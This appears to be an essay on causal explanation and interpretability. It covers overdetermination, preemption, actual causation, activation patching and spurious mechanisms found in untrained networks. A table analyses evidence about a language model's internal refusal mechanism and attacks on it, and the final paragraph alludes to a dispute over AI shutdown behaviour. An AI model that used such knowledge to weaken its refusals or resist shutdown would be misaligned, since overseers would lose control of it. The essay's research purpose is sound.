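| Yes (as submitted) | Yes (as submitted) | Refuse |
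| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Approve |

Removing either problem alone leaves the refusal in place, so someone who changes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce the output.

Editing inputs can still reveal both causes. A tester can remove both problems together and see the application approved, but must guess which features to combine. A tester who has a suitable clean application can instead add one problem at a time and see that each alone leads to a refusal.

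### Overdetermined X-rays

In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in an image classifier. Their method, CLEAR Image, takes a chest X-ray that the classifier labels as showing fluid around the lungs and uses a generative model to make a healthy-looking version. It then divides both images into matching segments and swaps segments between them.

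In one X-ray, replacing either segment 4 or segment 11 alone with its healthy counterpart had no effect on the classifier's output. Replacing both reduced the probability of disease from about 1 to 0.43, which changed the label to "healthy". Replacing one segment was enough to change the label for only 17% of X-rays, and most of the others needed two, three or four replacements.

To find overdetermination, CLEAR Image checks whether adding a single diseased segment to the healthy version of an X-ray would raise its probability of disease above 0.99. It calculates this from an equation fitted to the classifier's outputs. In one example, the healthy version has a total of −4.9 and segment 9 adds 11.7, giving 6.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.999. Segment 11 was also enough by itself. White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17% of X-rays, though they tested only 95 and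 the result depends on the 0.99 threshold.

LIME and Kernel SHAP, two popular methods for scoring how much each feature matters, can't represent this pattern because they model the probability as a sum of the segments' contributions. If two segments each contributed 0.99, the probability with both present would have to be 1.98.

### When one cause preempts another

Now suppose the lender's software checks the payment record first and stops as soon as it finds a missed payment, so it never reads this applicant's address. The missed payment caused the refusal, and the short stay at the address would have caused it only if the payment record had been clean. Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, which Billy's rock would have broken if hers hadn't.

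The software would make the same decisions if it checked the address first or always checked both. No set of edited applications could distinguish the three versions, even though the cause of this refusal differs between them.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. If she had been a woman with good credit, the bank would have rejected her without checking. Changing only her gender or only her credit therefore doesn't change the decision, even though the bank rejected her because of her gender.

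### Changing some variables and holding others

Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causation, on which Miller built his definitions, can handle both kinds of case. It concerns what caused a particular event, not what tends to cause events of that type. As in Miller's version, the cause and the outcome must both have occurred, and changing the cause must prevent the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) also requires that no smaller subset of the cause's values meets these conditions.

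When the lender's software always checks both problems, the missed payment and the short stay are together a cause of the refusal, and each is part of that cause. When it checks the payment record first, the model needs another variable, "address check failed". Its value for this applicant is "no", because the software refused the application before checking the address. If we remove the missed payment and hold this variable at "no", the software approves the application, so the missed payment is a cause by itself. The short stay isn't part of any cause, because the missed payment leads to a refusal whatever the address.

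The same method gives the right answer for Alice. She did not fail a credit check, because the bank never ran one. A man who had not failed a credit check would have got the loan, so her gender caused the refusal.

Two earlier versions of the definition also allow the other variables to take values they did not have, within limits. We can then suppose that the applicant had lived at the same address for years, in which case the missed payment alone would have decided the outcome. These versions therefore count each problem as a full cause of the overdetermined refusal. Under every version, the practical advice to the applicant is to fix both problems.

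What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern describes a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause. If it also records whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, lightning becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a strength, because adding such variables shows that the modeller cares how the fire started. But it also means that someone who knows only a system's inputs and outputs may not have the variables needed to identify causes correctly.

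Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, so he settles for showing that a definition is useful. Dyrkolbotn (2017) notes in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the exact meaning of these terms also "tends to remain elusive", and proposes definitions that don't presuppose any particular theory of causation.

### Computing actual causes for models

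Checking the definition by brute force quickly becomes impractical. If every variable has two possible values, each one can be changed, held at its actual value or left to follow its equation. With 28 variables, that gives 3²⁸ combinations, or about 23 trillion.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids checking these combinations one by one. The algorithm calculates the range of outputs that a neural network could give across a group of combinations. If nothing in that range would change the prediction, it discards the group. If the result is unclear, it splits the group and tries again. It found every minimal cause in cases with up to 28 variables, within a limit of three minutes per case.

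In experiments by Strobel and colleagues, 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause, so reporting only one would usually have left out others. These cases were not necessarily all overdetermined, because when a prediction requires two features together, changing either one alters it, and each is therefore a minimal cause. In a case study on US food assistance, treating the inputs as independent more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Of the causes reported this way, 14.9% were spurious according to the equations the researchers assumed.

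Halpern's definition requires only that holding some set of variables fixed reveals a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues' method, probabilistic causal impact, instead samples many sets at random and combines the results into a graded score. On a test model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with actual-causation verdicts in all ten checks. In Alice's case, the method ranked her credit above her gender when it held no variables fixed, and correctly ranked gender above credit when it held some fixed. Its main weakness is that random sampling can miss a rare set of variables that matters.

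Both methods require a causal model as input. Strobel and colleagues' equations describe how the inputs affect each other but represent the network as a single step, so they can't show whether it effectively checks one feature before another. Urbaniak and colleagues' method gets Alice's case right because its causal model specifies that the bank skips the credit check for women.

### Same outputs, different insides

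Knowing a model's output for every possible input still would not show how it works. For example, two circuits can compute XOR, the function "exactly one of A and B is true", in different ways. Circuit 1 computes whether at least one is true and whether both are, then outputs "yes" if at least one is true but not both. Circuit 2 computes whether only A is true and whether only B is, then outputs "yes" in either case.

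| A | B | Circuit 1: at least one? | Circuit 1: both? | Circuit 2: only A? | Circuit 2: only B? | Output of both circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Every counterfactual about A and B has the same answer for both circuits. But suppose the "both?" part of circuit 1 and the "only B?" part of circuit 2 break and always output "no". Circuit 1 now gives the wrong output when A and B are both true, and circuit 2 gives the wrong output when only B is true. Anyone repairing or modifying a circuit would need to know which one it was.

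Some ambiguities come from testing too few inputs, and better tests can reduce them. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that image classifiers often respond to the absence of something. A network may label a dog "Irish setter" partly because the dog lacks another breed's snout. If a counterfactual replaces the setter's snout with a spaniel's and the label changes, we can't tell whether the original snout counted for "setter" or the new one counted against it. Hesse and colleagues suggest also measuring how parts of other dogs' pictures affect the "setter" score. If a spaniel's snout lowers the score, the network is probably using the absence of such snouts.

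Examining a network's internals doesn't necessarily reveal a single mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They tested every part of the network that could work as a circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

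They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with 159 possible matches in total. Many of the 85 circuits and 159 matches presumably overlap, so these counts may exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, but the two algorithms are still different explanations of the same network.

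The problem got worse as the networks grew. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one interpretation. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in larger ones. They argue, reasonably, that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

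### Copying one internal value

The usual way to test a claim about a network's insides is activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run into another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a language model that has to choose between "is" and "are":

1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the value of one internal component.
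2. Run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace the component's value with the one from "The managers".
4. Measure how far the preference shifts towards "are".

Suppose "is" normally leads by 4 points but leads by only 1 after the replacement. The component then has an effect of 3 points, which suggests that it carries information about whether the subject is plural. Patching changes an intermediate step instead of an input, so it can provide evidence that input edits can't. For example, when A and B are both true, changing "both?" to "no" in circuit 1 changes the output, but copying a "no" into "only B?" in circuit 2 doesn't.

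Mueller argues that patching inherits two problems from counterfactuals. One is that it misses redundant causes. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, patching either one alone will have little effect, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters.

Preemption also occurs inside language models. Researchers have found that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, act as "backups" that take over when another head stops working. Mueller expects researchers to find the main head easily but to miss the backup unless they disable the main head first. That seems right when the backup is only partial. A perfect backup would hide both heads, because disabling the main head would leave the output unchanged.

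Mueller recommends testing combinations of components and activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, much as a tester might add a missed payment to an application that has none. Testing combinations takes a lot of computation, since a model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs.

It is less clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so patching any one of them has a measurable effect.

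### Causes that do not chain together

The other problem is that even if one event counterfactually depends on a second, and the second on a third, the first may not depend on the third. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

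The same can happen with numbers. Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 1, and raising B by 1 raises the output by 1. If raising A by 1 also lowers the output by 1 through another route, the two effects cancel and raising A does not change the output.

Mueller cites conditions from Halpern under which, if A causes B and B causes C, A is guaranteed to cause C. One set of conditions requires that A can produce every value B can take, and that every causal route from A to C passes through B. Single neurons rarely meet these conditions, because each layer contains many alternative routes. The complete set of values passed from one layer to the next can be a bottleneck that every route passes through, but it is much harder to interpret than a single component.

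Researchers therefore face a trade-off. Keeping only the components that affect the final output may leave out the steps that produce those components' values, but keeping every local cause makes the explanation too large to understand.

Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Earlier researchers had found a component in one of its layers that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their diagram showed nothing feeding into it, because their method had left out purely local causes. Mueller repeated the analysis using that component's activity as the outcome. The new diagram showed components for individual numbers feeding into one for lists of numbers, which fed into one for *increasing* lists, and a separate chain that began with commas.

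The new diagram also included a component for citations, perhaps only because the sample text contained many of them. Mueller suggests using more varied text to filter out such components. The example shows that local causes can be informative, but it is a single case, and Mueller labelled the components by hand.

### Three levels of causal claim

Patching a network provides a different kind of evidence from observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a "ladder of causation" with three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself justify claims at a higher one.

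Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does some internal activity correlate with refusing? | The activity can be used to predict refusals | This part of the model computes refusals |
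| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Changing it affects refusals in the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For a harmful prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work for other prompts |

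Activation patching usually provides evidence at the second level. If patching a component changes the output, the component is one way to control the output. It may not be the only way, and the model may not need it.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They based this on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", but acknowledged that some researchers may use these words out of habit. The result is therefore better evidence of how researchers write than of how often they are wrong.

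Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims about models as largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for claims about specific internal values. Researchers can test those by rerunning the same prompt with the values changed and all other inputs and random draws held fixed. The view is more persuasive for claims about concepts. Testing "had the model considered this request harmless, it would have answered" would require knowing which internal values represent that judgement.

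The ladder ranks causal claims by their strength, not by how much they reveal about the model's internals. "With no missed payment, the score would have been 5" is a true counterfactual at the highest level, but it doesn't explain how the model calculates the score.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Some methods find a convincing mechanism even where none can exist. Causal abstraction, a popular approach, starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for internal network activity that matches the algorithm's intermediate steps. To test the match, researchers replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value from another input, make the corresponding replacement in the network, and check whether the outputs agree.

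Researchers usually restrict the match to linear functions of the network's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The proof also assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. Roughly, if the network's activity still contains the whole input, a sufficiently powerful mapping can supply the structure that the network lacks.

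The experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a powerful nonlinear mapping, the test gave a perfect match between this algorithm and untrained Pythia models, whose weights were still random and which could not do the task.

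Two results suggest that the test can still be useful with more restrictions. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after training, roughly when the model learned the task. The nonlinear mapping failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not been trained on, which suggests that it had partly memorised its examples. They still found no principled way to decide how powerful a mapping should be, because some networks may store information nonlinearly.

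*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem is widespread. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance findings. The paper lists interpretability methods that have similarly produced plausible explanations of random networks, including ones that highlight important pixels, predict concepts from internal activity or search for circuits.

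The paper gives a small demonstration with a randomised version of the language model BERT. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could predict the sentiment of film-review sentences to some extent. Random processing can preserve information about which words were in a sentence, so the classifier's success does not show that the network itself had computed the sentiment.

The proposed safeguard is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and see how much stronger the result is for the trained one. Like a control edit, this comparison can expose a method that finds mechanisms even where there are none. But a stronger result for the trained network doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits.

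### When input-output knowledge is enough

One could respond that an explanation can be useful without identifying the true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that if the goal is to predict or control a model, it may not matter that several explanations work equally well. Even understanding the mechanism doesn't guarantee a successful repair. Mueller cites evidence that the components with the largest measured effects aren't always the best places to edit a model.

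Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test is informative only if the same dependence holds elsewhere. They cite edits to models that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, and classifiers of internal activity that failed on new kinds of data. Knowing why a method works would help researchers predict when it will fail. Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the purpose:

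| Purpose | Is reliable input-output knowledge enough? |
|---|---|
| Tell an applicant what would have led to approval | Yes, as long as the lender still uses the same model |
| Check whether gender can affect a decision | Yes for the cases tested, but the auditor should also try combinations of changes |
| Confirm that a fix works | Yes, for inputs similar to those tested |
| Find out which cause operated when one may have preempted another | No, this requires knowing which steps ran |
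| Remove one behaviour by editing the network's internal numbers | It can show whether the edit worked, but not where to make it |
| Predict behaviour in very different conditions | Only if the same dependence holds there, which the original tests can't establish |

Developers can handle the film-review classifier's reliance on ratings such as "7/10" without knowing which neurons detect the ratings. The dispute about shutdown is harder to settle with input-output tests. If the competing explanations make different predictions only in situations that nobody can safely create, researchers will need evidence from inside the model.
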